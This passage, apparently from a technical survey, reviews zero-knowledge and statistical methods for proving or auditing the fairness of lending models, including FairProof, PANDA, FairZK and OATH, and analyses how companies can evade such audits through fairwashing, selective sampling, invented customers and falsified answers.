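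The large radii look suspicious. For one network on Adult, they were all about 18 standard deviations or more, but two people picked at random from that dataset are typically only about $\sqrt{2 \times 38} \approx 8.7$ apart, using Zhang and colleagues' count of 38 standardised features. So this network probably gives almost everyone the same decision. A lender that refused every applicant would score perfectly on this measure, so a regulator should ask for a proof of accuracy as well.

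A small radius is also weak evidence of unfairness. Suppose the example network ignored sex, so that $h = \max(0, 3u - 4v)$. An applicant with $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0$ would get the loan with a radius of only 0.04, because a slightly poorer applicant would be refused. Any useful model has people near its cut-off, and they all get small radii. Most customers would learn more from a proof that changing their sex alone would not have changed the decision. This requires only one proof of inference for each value of the attribute.

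### Certificates for larger networks

FairProof's exponential growth comes from checking the regions one by one. PANDA, a system presented in *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), avoids this. It builds on CROWN, an established method that bounds each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if the input $z$ to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between $z$ and $\tfrac{3}{4}(z+1)$. Combining these lines layer by layer bounds the network's final scores for every input in a small box around the applicant. If the bounds show that no other answer can score higher than the current one, the decision cannot change anywhere in the box.

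The lender again does the calculation outside the proof and proves only that the lines and their combinations are valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters that recognises handwritten digits, proving took 226 seconds and verification took under 10 seconds. On FairProof's Adult network, with layers of eight and two units, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half of FairProof's time, but its proof was much larger, at 4 megabytes. FairProof could not run on the smallest digit network, with layers of 20 units.

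Zhong and colleagues timed a version of the code without zero knowledge and estimate that adding it would raise proving time by a small constant factor. The benchmarks also cover robustness, meaning that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged. To prove individual fairness this way, the lender would have to repeat the proof for each value of the sensitive attribute and show that the decisions match.

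A failed PANDA certificate does not show that a decision is unstable. CROWN can confirm many true claims, but its straight-line bounds may be too loose to confirm others. A regulator who wants to show a violation needs a counterexample, such as two applications that differ only in sex but get different decisions. A successful certificate covers only inputs close to one applicant's, and Zhong and colleagues warn that model owners could present certificates selectively.

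### Bounding the gap between two groups

FairZK deals with groups instead of individuals. It needs two facts about each feature $i$ of the applicants:

- $\delta_i$, the difference between the two groups' averages
- $\Delta_i$, the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group.

The simplest case is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum $z = \langle w, x \rangle$ and turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The slope of the sigmoid is at most $L = 1/4$, so the difference between two people's scores is at most a quarter of the difference between their sums.

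Let $\bar z_A$ and $\bar z_B$ be the two groups' average sums, and let $\Delta_z$ be the furthest that anyone's sum lies from their group's average. Everyone's score in group A is then within $L\Delta_z$ of $\sigma(\bar z_A)$, so the group's average score is too. The same goes for group B. The gap between the two average scores is therefore at most

$$|\sigma(\bar z_A) - \sigma(\bar z_B)| + 2L\Delta_z \ \leq\ L\,|\bar z_A - \bar z_B| + 2L\Delta_z.$$

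Because $z$ is a weighted sum, $\bar z_A - \bar z_B$ is exactly $\langle w, \delta \rangle$. And nobody's sum can stray further from the average than $\langle |w|, \Delta \rangle$, which is what happens if all their features deviate as far as possible in the worst direction. Putting these in gives the bound that FairZK proves:

$$\text{gap} \ \leq\ \tfrac{1}{4}\,|\langle w, \delta \rangle| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\langle |w|, \Delta \rangle.$$

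Suppose a lender's model uses income and debt, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with weights 1 and −0.5.

| | Income | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight $w$ | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average in group A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average in group B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Difference $\delta$ | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Largest deviation $\Delta$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first term is ¼ × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.0375. The second is ½ × (0.4 + 0.15) = 0.275. So the lender can prove that the average scores differ by at most 0.3125. If all applicants were close to their group's average, the scores would be about 0.611 and 0.574, a gap of less than 0.04.

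Most of the bound comes from the second term, which does not depend on differences between the groups, so the bound would be 0.275 even if the groups were identical. The bound also depends on the most extreme applicant. If one very rich applicant raised the largest deviation in income from 0.4 to 3.4, the bound would rise to about 1.8, although average scores can differ by at most 1.

### Deep networks and the spectral norm

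In a deep network, FairZK applies the same reasoning layer by layer. The difference between the groups' averages is now a list of numbers, one for each unit, and each layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$. The spectral norm $\lVert W \rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any such list. If $\delta^{\ell}$ is the difference after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta^{\ell}$ holds the largest deviations in that layer, then

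$$\lVert \delta^{\ell} \rVert_2 \leq L\,\lVert W^{\ell-1} \rVert_2\,\lVert \delta^{\ell-1} \rVert_2 + 2L\,\lVert \Delta^{\ell} \rVert_2.$$

Each layer's deviations come from those of the layer before it, multiplied by the absolute values of the weights.

Computing a spectral norm inside a proof is slow because the work grows with the cube of the matrix's size. FairZK has the owner compute it outside the proof, as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $WW^T$, and then prove that the result is correct. A dishonest owner could leave out the largest eigenvalue and list a smaller one twice. To prevent this, the owner must supply a full set of eigenvectors and prove that they are orthogonal, up to a small rounding error. The work then grows only with the square of the matrix's size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this is 1,045 times as fast as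 a general-purpose proof.

The FairZK paper compares FairZK with two alternatives. One proves the model's prediction for every record in a dataset. The other is OATH, the protocol in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), which measures group fairness on real queries. In this comparison, OATH proves 7,600 predictions.

| Model trained on Adult | Proving every prediction | OATH | FairZK |
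| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 5.4 s | 0.96 s | 0.003 s |
| Three-layer network | 40.3 s | 5.8 s | 0.47 s |
| Seven-layer network, 47 million parameters | – | – | 343 s |

The first two rows are measurements on the same laptop with the same proof software. For a model with 42.5 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 115 days with OATH and 6,227 days for proving every prediction. The lower estimate is about 29,000 times FairZK's 343 seconds. FairZK's advantage shrinks when there is little data. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, proving every prediction of a small network took only 3.1 times as long as FairZK. FairZK's proofs are also large. The proof for the largest network is 1,175 megabytes and takes 16 seconds to verify.

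The slower methods prove something stronger, though. They establish how the model treated actual records, while FairZK establishes only an upper limit.

### Bounds above 1

Zhang and colleagues computed the bound for 18 models (nine logistic regressions and nine deep networks) and compared it with the real gap. All 18 bounds are above 1, so none of them rules out any possible gap.

| Model | Real gap | FairZK's bound | Accuracy |
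| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, logistic regression, no fairness training | 0.192 | 10.32 | 83.2% |
| Adult, logistic regression, most fairness training | 0.048 | 1.17 | 78.8% |
| Adult, deep network, some fairness training | 0.095 | 56.99 | 78.8% |
| Adult, deep network, most fairness training | 0.007 | 54.79 | 79.7% |
| German Credit, deep network, no fairness training | 0.087 | 2,021.59 | 75.0% |

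They admit this and suggest treating the number as a score instead of a limit. Among models of the same type on the same dataset, the fairer ones did have lower scores. But the score can be a poor measure of how much fairer one model is than another. From one deep network on Adult to the other, the real gap falls by more than 90% but the score falls by only 4%. Scores for different types of model are not comparable, so Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting for a network's size or publishing reference scores from public models. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that it was unclear how the values relate to a model's fairness. A regulator therefore has no good basis for setting a pass mark yet, and a high score is not evidence of discrimination.

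A low score can also mislead, because FairZK bounds the gap in average scores, while lenders make decisions with a cut-off. In the two-feature model, suppose everyone is close to their group's average, with scores of about 0.611 in group A and 0.574 in group B. A lender that approves scores above 0.6 would approve everyone in A and nobody in B. The demographic parity gap would be 1, even though the bound of 0.3125 on the gap in average scores is correct.

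The lender could also lower the bound without changing any decisions. If it divided both weights by 10 and moved the cut-off from 0.6 to about 0.51, it would approve the same people, but the bound would drop to 0.031. For models that make yes-or-no decisions, this flaw is more serious than the bound's looseness, because a tighter bound on average scores would not fix it.

### Who vouches for the applicant statistics

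FairZK needs no individual records, but someone has to supply $\delta$ and $\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking them from public statistics, such as US Census Bureau data. This could work for the average incomes of men and women. It is less likely to work for the largest deviation, which depends on the most extreme person, or for features that the lender has constructed. A lender's applicants may also differ from the general population.

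Alternatively, a third party with a private dataset can commit to it and prove that it computed the statistics correctly. This took 13.6 seconds for Adult, longer than proving every prediction of the logistic model directly. The benefit is that the lender never sees the records, so it cannot tailor the model to them. But as with the training records in ZkAudit, the proof does not show that the data is genuine. Leaving out the extreme applicants would make the bound too low, so the lender should not supply the data.

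FairZK can also bound equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. For this bound, the statistics must cover only those people, so the audit again needs repayment records.

### One kind of fairness at a time

A good FairProof certificate is weak evidence of group fairness. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 and ignores sex. Applicants far from that threshold all get large radii. But if 80% of men and 40% of women earn more than 30,000, the demographic parity gap is 0.4. FairProof's distance also excludes only the attributes listed as sensitive. If job is not listed, two people with different jobs count as dissimilar, so a model that penalised a job held mostly by women could keep its large radii.

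Group fairness also does not guarantee that individuals are treated fairly. A lender could approve the richer half of men and the poorer half of women. The approval rates would be equal, but if men and women had the same income distribution, changing an applicant's sex would reverse every decision.

Yadav and colleagues do not consider individual fairness the perfect measure and doubt that one exists. They also warn that companies might find ways to game their system. A lender that can choose its own measure will choose one that its model passes, so the regulator should name the measure, the sensitive attributes and the cut-off in advance.

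## Proving group fairness on the queries a deployed model answers

A lender's approval rates depend on who applies, so an auditor needs data about applicants as well as the model's weights to check whether men and women get loans at similar rates. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023) uses the lender's own training set for this.

The system covers decision trees. An ordinary learning algorithm picks each comparison in the tree by how well it separates people who repaid from those who defaulted. The fairness-aware version also measures how well each comparison separates the sensitive groups, and rejects any that separates them too well. The lender commits to the training data and the tree, and proves in zero knowledge that the tree obeys this rule. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023),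 certification takes less than two minutes.

Shamsabadi and colleagues chose to certify training because an audit of a finished model can depend heavily on the test samples. But their certificate depends on the training data in much the same way. Suppose that 60% of the men and 60% of the women in a lender's training data earn more than 30,000. Splitting on that income then doesn't separate the sexes, so a tree that approves everyone above it passes. But if 80% of the men and 40% of the women who apply earn that much, the tree's demographic parity gap is 0.4. The training data and the applicants might differ like this because the lender picked the data dishonestly or because its applicants have changed since.

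The certificate also doesn't show that the lender uses the certified tree. Every customer would need a proof of inference showing that their decision came from that tree. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* lets anyone check a tree's fairness certificate, not only an auditor who takes part in the proof, but the certificate is still not evidence about the decisions customers get.

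*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) measures the fairness gap between groups on the queries a deployed model answers. It has three phases: certifying the model, answering customers, and auditing the answers later.

### Certifying the model

The lender can train any model that gives each applicant a score. It then uses a method from Hardt and colleagues to search for a cut-off for each group that makes the groups' approval rates close enough. It commits to the model, the cut-offs and a calibration set, and proves that the parity gap on this set is at most a public threshold $\theta$. The proof covers only the resulting decisions, not the training or the search for cut-offs. Proving those steps too would take far more computation.

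With separate cut-offs of 0.60 for men and 0.55 for women, a man and a woman who both score 0.58 get different decisions because of their sex. But the proof requires only a small fairness gap between the groups, so a lender that isn't allowed to use sex in its decisions can set one cut-off for everyone, as long as its model passes with it.

By default, the lender chooses the calibration set, which could be as unrepresentative as the training file in the example above. Franzese and colleagues considered having the auditor supply it, but decided against this because collecting data is slow and expensive and a dishonest auditor could rig the set. Instead, they rely on the later audit to expose a bad calibration set. Luck and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with OATH, agree that the first check is weak when the owner picks the data and that customers' queries provide a fallback.

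### Answering customers

A proof of inference for every customer would be slow, so in the second phase the lender and the customer only create a record that neither can alter later:

1. They jointly generate a random number $r$, so that neither controls it.
2. The customer sends the application $q$, with a digital signature on $q$ and $r$.
3. The lender checks the signature, computes the decision $o$, and returns it with its own signature on $q$, $r$ and $o$.
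4. The customer checks that signature and sends the auditor the hash $H(q, r, o)$.

The hash is a commitment, so the auditor learns nothing from it about the application or the decision. It can be posted on a web server for the auditor to collect later. If the lender's records don't match the customer's hash, the signatures show who cheated. As Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, the customer has to reveal the application to settle the dispute, so some privacy is lost.

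### Auditing the answers

In the third phase, the lender commits to every application and decision on record. For each value $x$, it holds a tag

$$M = K + \Delta x,$$

where only the auditor knows $K$ and $\Delta$. To replace $x$ with $x'$, the lender would need the tag $M + \Delta(x' - x)$, so it would have to guess $\Delta$. Adding two tags gives a valid tag for the sum of the two values, so additions need no communication, and multiplications need only a little. This makes it cheap to count applicants and approvals in each group over the whole record and prove that the gap is at most $\theta$. The drawback is that the proof convinces only the auditor who holds $\Delta$, since anyone who knows $\Delta$ can forge tags.

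So far the lender could have entered false decisions in the record. OATH therefore draws a random sample of $\nu$ answers from each group, and for each one the lender has to prove two things:

- The certified model, given $q$ and $r$, produces $o$.
- The recorded $q$, $r$ and $o$ match the hash that the customer sent.

Suppose the lender secretly uses another model and refuses someone the certified model would have approved. The first check fails if the lender records the refusal, and the second fails if it records an approval.

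Cryptographers call this approach cut-and-choose, in which one party prepares many items and the other picks some at random to inspect. It works because the lender must commit to the whole record before it knows which answers the auditor will pick. Drawing the sample is harder because the auditor is not supposed to see who belongs to which group. The auditor sends a random ordering for each group, and the lender proves that it selected the first $\nu$ members in that order. The auditor learns the size of each group and which entries are in the sample. Franzese and colleagues also give a slower version that hides the sample.

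### How many answers to check

If the lender falsified a share $f$ of its answers and the auditor checks $n$ at random, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a lender falsified 1% of its answers, 100 checks catch it 63.4% of the time, 300 checks 95.1% and 500 checks 99.3%. As with Kang and colleagues' spot checks, the sample doesn't have to grow with traffic, because the formula doesn't include the number of customers.

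But the formula concerns shares of answers, and one percent of a million answers is 10,000 people. A lender that wronged only ten people out of that million would have about a 7% chance of being caught, even with 7,600 checks, if the groups were of equal size. OATH therefore protects the groups' approval rates much better than it protects any one customer.

The paper's own bound starts from the gap. To change the measured gap by $\epsilon$, the lender has to falsify shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the two groups' answers that add up to at least $\epsilon$, so at least one of them is $\epsilon/2$ or more. With $\nu$ checks per group, the chance of catching the lender is therefore at least

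$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}.$$

Suppose the limit is 0.15 and the true gap is 0.16. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the lender could pass by falsifying 50 decisions in each, or 0.5%. By this bound, 500 checks per group would leave it up to an 8% chance of escaping. Franzese and colleagues use 3,800 per group, or 7,600 in all:

| Change in the measured gap | Highest chance of escaping |
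| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0000005% |
| 0.005 | 0.007% |
| 0.0025 | 0.9% |

(One passage in the paper gives the first figure for $\nu$ = 1,000, but the formula gives about 0.7% at that value.) The bound is conservative because it counts only one group's sample. If a lender splits its changes between the groups, it can be caught in either sample. If it makes them all in one group, the share of changes in that group doubles. When both samples are counted, the lender's chance of escaping is at most the square of the paper's figure.

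The bound appears to fail, however, if the lender falsifies group membership instead of decisions. Suppose that 990,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the lender approves 80% of the men and 40% of the women. It then records 5,000 of the refused women as men. The records now show 4,000 of 5,000 women approved, or 80%, and the gap almost disappears. Yet only 0.5% of the records in the men's group are false, and none in the women's. With 300 checks per group, the lender would escape detection 22% of the time, whereas the bound implies that this is practically impossible. With 3,800 checks, the auditor would still almost certainly catch the lender, but the protection weakens as the minority gets smaller. The published proof covers this case only with a one-sentence claim that the analysis holds whatever the group sizes.

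The 2025 version of OATH may have fixed this. According to Rathi and colleagues, customers also commit to their sensitive attributes, and the audit checks those values. If it checks them for every record and not just the sample, relabelling no longer works.

### Running times and the 1,343-fold speed-up

Franzese and colleagues tested OATH on five public datasets, simulating all the parties on one laptop. These are the times for logistic regression, with 7,600 answers checked in the audit:

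| Dataset | Records | Sensitive attribute | Certification | Each customer | Audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,151 | Race | 14 s | 0.25 s | 4,965 s |
| Communities and Crime | 1,993 | Race | 10 s | 0.23 s | 5,001 s |
| Default Credit | 30,000 | Age | 154 s | 0.23 s | 5,004 s |
| Adult | 45,222 | Sex | 157 s | 0.22 s | 4,985 s |
| German Credit | 800 | Foreign-worker status | 12 s | 0.23 s | 5,081 s |

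An audit takes about 83 minutes, most of it spent checking the customers' hashes rather than the model. Using a small neural network with layers of 20, 10 and 2 units therefore raises the audit time on Adult by less than a fifth, to 5,875 seconds, though it raises the certification time from 157 seconds to 4,993. Zhang and colleagues reported a much lower time for OATH on Adult, 0.96 seconds, because they used faster proof software and seem to have timed the predictions without the hash checks.

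Franzese and colleagues' headline result is that OATH is 1,343 times faster than FairProof, an earlier system, for a 130-parameter network on the Adult dataset with a million customers. They put FairProof at 316.8 seconds per customer and OATH at 0.236. But the comparison counts 80.4 seconds for every FairProof customer for proofs that the lender makes only once, before serving anyone. Counting those proofs once reduces the speed-up to about 1,000. The two systems also prove different things, since FairProof gives each customer an individual certificate and OATH gives the auditor one result about groups.

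It is more informative to compare OATH with proving every answer using the same proof system. For larger networks, Franzese and colleagues estimated these times instead of measuring them, again for a million customers:

| Network | Parameters | Proving every answer, per customer | OATH, per customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 5.9 s | 0.34 s |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 333 s | 6.4 s |
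| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 535 s | 10 s |

The speed-up is 17-fold for the smallest network and a little over 50-fold for the others, but it depends on having many customers. For ResNet-101, the estimate includes 10,358 proofs for certification and 7,600 for the audit, however many customers the lender has. With fewer than about 18,000 customers, it would be quicker to prove every answer. Smaller lenders could still benefit if they used a smaller calibration set or accepted fewer checks.

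### Other measures of fairness

Besides demographic parity, the 2024 version of OATH supports equalized odds and two related measures that compare people with the same outcome. Auditing these requires data on who repaid. The customer's hash does not cover repayment, which happens later, so the audit again depends on repayment records that nobody has checked.

Rathi and colleagues, in a student project at MIT, extended OATH to individual fairness. In one version, the lender runs the model twice for each customer, the second time with the sensitive attribute flipped, and proves that the decisions match. Comparing the decisions takes little time, but the time-consuming checks have to cover twice as many records. A lender with separate cut-offs for men and women would fail this test if any customer's score fell between the two cut-offs.

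Their other version compares every pair of similar customers. A million customers make about 500 billion pairs, so this is practical only for small records. Its security bound also looks too optimistic. Rathi and colleagues assume that a lender who wants to change the result for 1% of pairs must falsify at least 10% of its answers. But one customer's false answer can affect every pair that includes that customer, so falsifying 0.5% could be enough.

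### What OATH needs from customers and regulators

Every customer needs a signing key and software that sends the hash. Franzese and colleagues have kept the work required of customers small, and customers don't have to take part in the audit itself. But the software would probably be the lender's own app or website, so the lender could make it send any hash. The regulator should provide the software or at least inspect it.

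A lender can also keep unwanted applicants out of the audit by never answering them, because customers send their hash only after receiving a validly signed decision. Confidential Guardian targets a similar abuse, in which a lender puts people through endless reviews. The regulator could bring unanswered applicants into the audit by having customers also register a commitment when they apply, and treating applications that go unanswered for too long as refusals.

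The audit comes after the decisions, so some people may already have lost a loan or a job by the time the auditor finds a problem. The first phase partly addresses this by testing the model before anyone uses it, but it uses the lender's data. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger check before deployment. More frequent audits would also limit the harm. An audit of a logistic regression takes 83 minutes, so a regulator could easily demand one a month. For ResNet-101, the 7,600 proofs alone would take about 47 days at the estimated speed, unless the lender split the work between many machines.

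The sensitive attribute comes from the customer's application, so the lender sees it even though the auditor doesn't. Franzese and colleagues assume that customers tell the truth, and point out that lying on a loan application carries legal liability. That assumption is reasonable for facts that a lender asks for and can check. If the lender never asks about race, however, the auditor needs another way to measure fairness.

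The most serious problem is that a company can invent customers. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men but only 40% of women, or 4,000 of 10,000. It invents 5,000 women with excellent finances, and the certified model approves them all. The record now shows 9,000 approvals among 15,000 women, which is also 60%. Every signature is valid and the certified model did make every decision, so the audit passes however many answers the auditor checks.

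Franzese and colleagues rule out invented customers by assuming that someone has authenticated all customers beforehand and that the lender, the auditor and the customers do not collude. They defend the second assumption by pointing to the severe legal penalties for collusion between companies and regulators, but a lender can invent customers without the regulator's help. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, so a regulator could have an independent body issue one signing key to each real person. This would be much harder for an online service that lets people sign up with just an email address.

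## When the model owner chooses what the auditor sees

A company can also shape the evidence an auditor relies on without inventing customers. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025) reports that in 2024, Japanese regulators were upset about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. The regulators were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and for the last four days of the effort they found none. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook"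 for other countries.

Meta denies that this was misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. But the regulators were judging all of Meta's ads by a sample that Meta had cleaned up. A zero-knowledge proof would not have helped them, since every search result was genuine.

### Fairwashing

Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing when it concerns fairness. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defines it as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. The paper studies companies that explain a secret model by presenting a simpler one. Its program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce most of an unfair model's decisions but have a smaller demographic parity gap. The company can then show the auditor one of these lists as its explanation. A follow-up,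 *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that such explanations can also fit decisions about people outside the data used to build them, so they are hard to expose.

*Fair Enough?* (2023) extends the term "fairwashing" beyond explanations to include publishing an unrepresentative sample of a company's decisions, or giving the auditor different answers than customers get.

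### Publishing the right decisions

Suppose a lender publishes 2,000 of its past decisions so that anyone can compute the gap between men and women. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that the lender can make an unfair system look fair by choosing which decisions to publish, without altering any of them. A crude selection would be noticeable because the published applicants would differ from the lender's applicants as a whole, for instance in income, but a careful selection avoids this. In a simulation with loan data, the real gap was 0.2 and the published gap was below 0.1. At suitable settings, a standard statistical test flagged the chosen samples about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag honest ones.

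The results were similar on Adult and on COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida. At suitable settings, the chosen samples resembled independent reference data as closely as random samples did.

All this depends on the auditor having reference data about the applicants but not about the decisions they received. An auditor who learned the decisions for a random group of applicants could compute the gap directly.

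In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) study a checker with much more information. It is a supervisory authority that can compare the company's sample with the full dataset, using seven statistical tests. Like Relman Colfax, they measure fairness by the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, with 0.8 as the pass mark. The table shows the highest ratio that a company could present undetected if it knew which tests the authority would use.

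| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US census, public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The fraud data is easy to manipulate because only about 1% of cases are positive, so a few records can change the ratio a lot. Doubling the sample helps on every dataset, but two of the four companies would still pass. Lafargue and colleagues recommend that auditors use large samples, combine tests, and not let the company choose the sample. The last recommendation seems by far the most useful. An authority that holds the full data can compute the true ratio directly, and an auditor without that data would detect less than the table suggests.

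### How few false answers it takes

If the auditor picks the applicants, the lender can still lie about the model's decisions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many lies it needs. Let $d$ be the model's true parity gap on the audit set, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap allowed, and $n_{\min}$ the size of the smaller group. One false answer changes the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$, so to pass, the lender must falsify at least

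$$m \geq \lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

answers. With 200 men and 200 women, two false answers out of 400 are enough to hide one percentage point of excess gap. Hiding five points takes ten. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are women, it takes two.

The auditor can try to catch this with canaries, which are applicants for whom it already knows the model's real decision, perhaps because it applied through the lender's public website. If the audit set of $n$ applicants contains $k$ canaries, and the lender fails to recognise each one with probability $q$, the chance of catching a false answer is

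$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

If the lender gives two false answers out of 400 and $q = 0.8$, the auditor has a 2% chance of catching it with five canaries and only an 18% chance with 50. The auditor therefore needs either more knowledge of its own or a way to make the lender give more false answers.

### What the auditor already knows

An auditor may have a private dataset with known outcomes. A good model should get most of these right, so an owner that doctors its answers to look fair may make suspiciously many mistakes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a public dataset is useless for this purpose, because an owner that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. A private dataset doesn't help either if its outcomes already satisfy demographic parity,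 because doctored answers then don't look inaccurate.

In experiments on US employment data and photographs of celebrities, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the auditors used up to 5,000 records instead of 100, the gap that owners could hide fell to zero in only one of four cases, where the model had to recognise whether a person was smiling. Good models make few errors on this easy task, so extra errors are easy to notice. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a dishonest lender could probably hide a large gap.

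The auditor can instead compare the owner's answers with what users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor whose only interface is run by the owner cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold, however many queries it sends. The paper cites discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections.

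The second source doesn't have to match the first perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often honest answers would fail to match. In a test on Adult, the auditor inferred gender from names and was right 94.2% of the time. An honest owner would then produce mismatches in 5.8% of cases. If the owner falsified a share $\gamma$ of the answers, the rate would be

$$0.942\,\gamma + 0.058\,(1-\gamma),$$

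which is 14.6% for $\gamma = 0.1$. In 127 comparisons, the auditor would expect about 19 mismatches instead of 7. The paper reports a 70% chance of detection with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries in total. The auditor must get the 94.2% figure from independent data such as a census. An owner who supplied it could understate the accuracy and pass off its false answers as noise.

### Hiding the questions

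Godinot and colleagues take the second route and make the owner tell more lies. In their oblivious audit, the owner answers a large pool of questions without learning which ones count:

1. The owner and the auditor agree on a pool of applicants.
2. The owner runs its model on the whole pool, stores the decisions in a table, and commits to the table.
3. The auditor picks a random audit set from the pool and retrieves those decisions without revealing its choice.

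The third step uses private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position it wants to read and a 0 everywhere else. The owner multiplies its table by this list without decrypting it, and the auditor decrypts the result. The owner does the same calculation whichever position the auditor picked, so it learns nothing about the choice. The commitment prevents the owner from changing the table during the audit. A query to a 128-kilobyte table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, takes around a millisecond.

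The auditor can apparently learn more than in an ordinary audit of the same size, although Godinot and colleagues state otherwise. Ordinary private information retrieval protects the person asking but not the owner of the table, and each reply in this scheme contains a whole column of the table. An owner worried about copycat models should insist on a version that protects both sides.

Because the owner doesn't know the audit set, it has to make the pool as a whole look fair, with a margin for bad luck in the draw. If $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the pool and $d_C$ is the true gap there, the owner can pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ by falsifying

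$$\left\lceil \left(|d_C| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min} \right\rceil$$

answers. In the experiments, the owner wants to hide half of its gap and have an 80% chance of passing, and the auditor has 50 canaries. The pool is twice the size of the audit set.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, oblivious |
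| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Default Credit, sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay (social media posts), language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The low detection rates for HateDay are less worrying than they look, because the owner is hiding a gap of only about 0.4 percentage points.

However, the table probably overstates the benefit, because the formula gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass but may be more than the owner needs. In all these cases, the margin under the square root is larger than the allowed gap, so Godinot and colleagues have the owner erase its entire gap instead of half, which doubles the share of false answers. The bigger pool doubles the number of false answers again but doesn't improve detection, which depends on the share.

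A less cautious owner could give fewer false answers. For COMPAS and race, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 would give an 80% chance of passing. Fifty canaries would catch that owner about 75% of the time, not much more than the 68% in an ordinary audit.

An oblivious audit is still useful because it takes few resources and requires no change to the model. But the owner knows who is in the pool and can treat them all specially, so the result means little if the pool doesn't resemble the owner's real customers.

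### A different model after the audit

An owner can also answer every question truthfully and replace the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do if the new model must agree with the old one on the audited records but can decide everything else freely. To widen the gap, the owner would approve people it had refused in the favoured group and refuse people it had approved in the other group. Let $N$ be the number of such people, $B$ the number of records the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Even if the auditor picks the best possible records to check, the owner can increase the gap by at least

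$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}.$$

Suppose a lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants and approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Then $N$ is 900, the sum of 400 refused men and 500 approved women. If an auditor checks 100 records, the approval gap could still grow by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9. If the auditor checks 400, the gap could still grow by 0.5. The auditor must check 900 to rule out any increase.

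It gets worse if the audit set must contain equal numbers from both groups and also estimate the model's gap to within a tolerance $\alpha$. The auditor then has to spend some of its checks on people whose decisions the owner has no reason to change. For equally large groups, the increase becomes

$$\frac{N - \frac{B}{2}(1+t)}{s_{\max}},$$

where $t$ is the original gap plus $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 400 checks, the lender in the example could increase its gap by 0.67 instead of 0.5.

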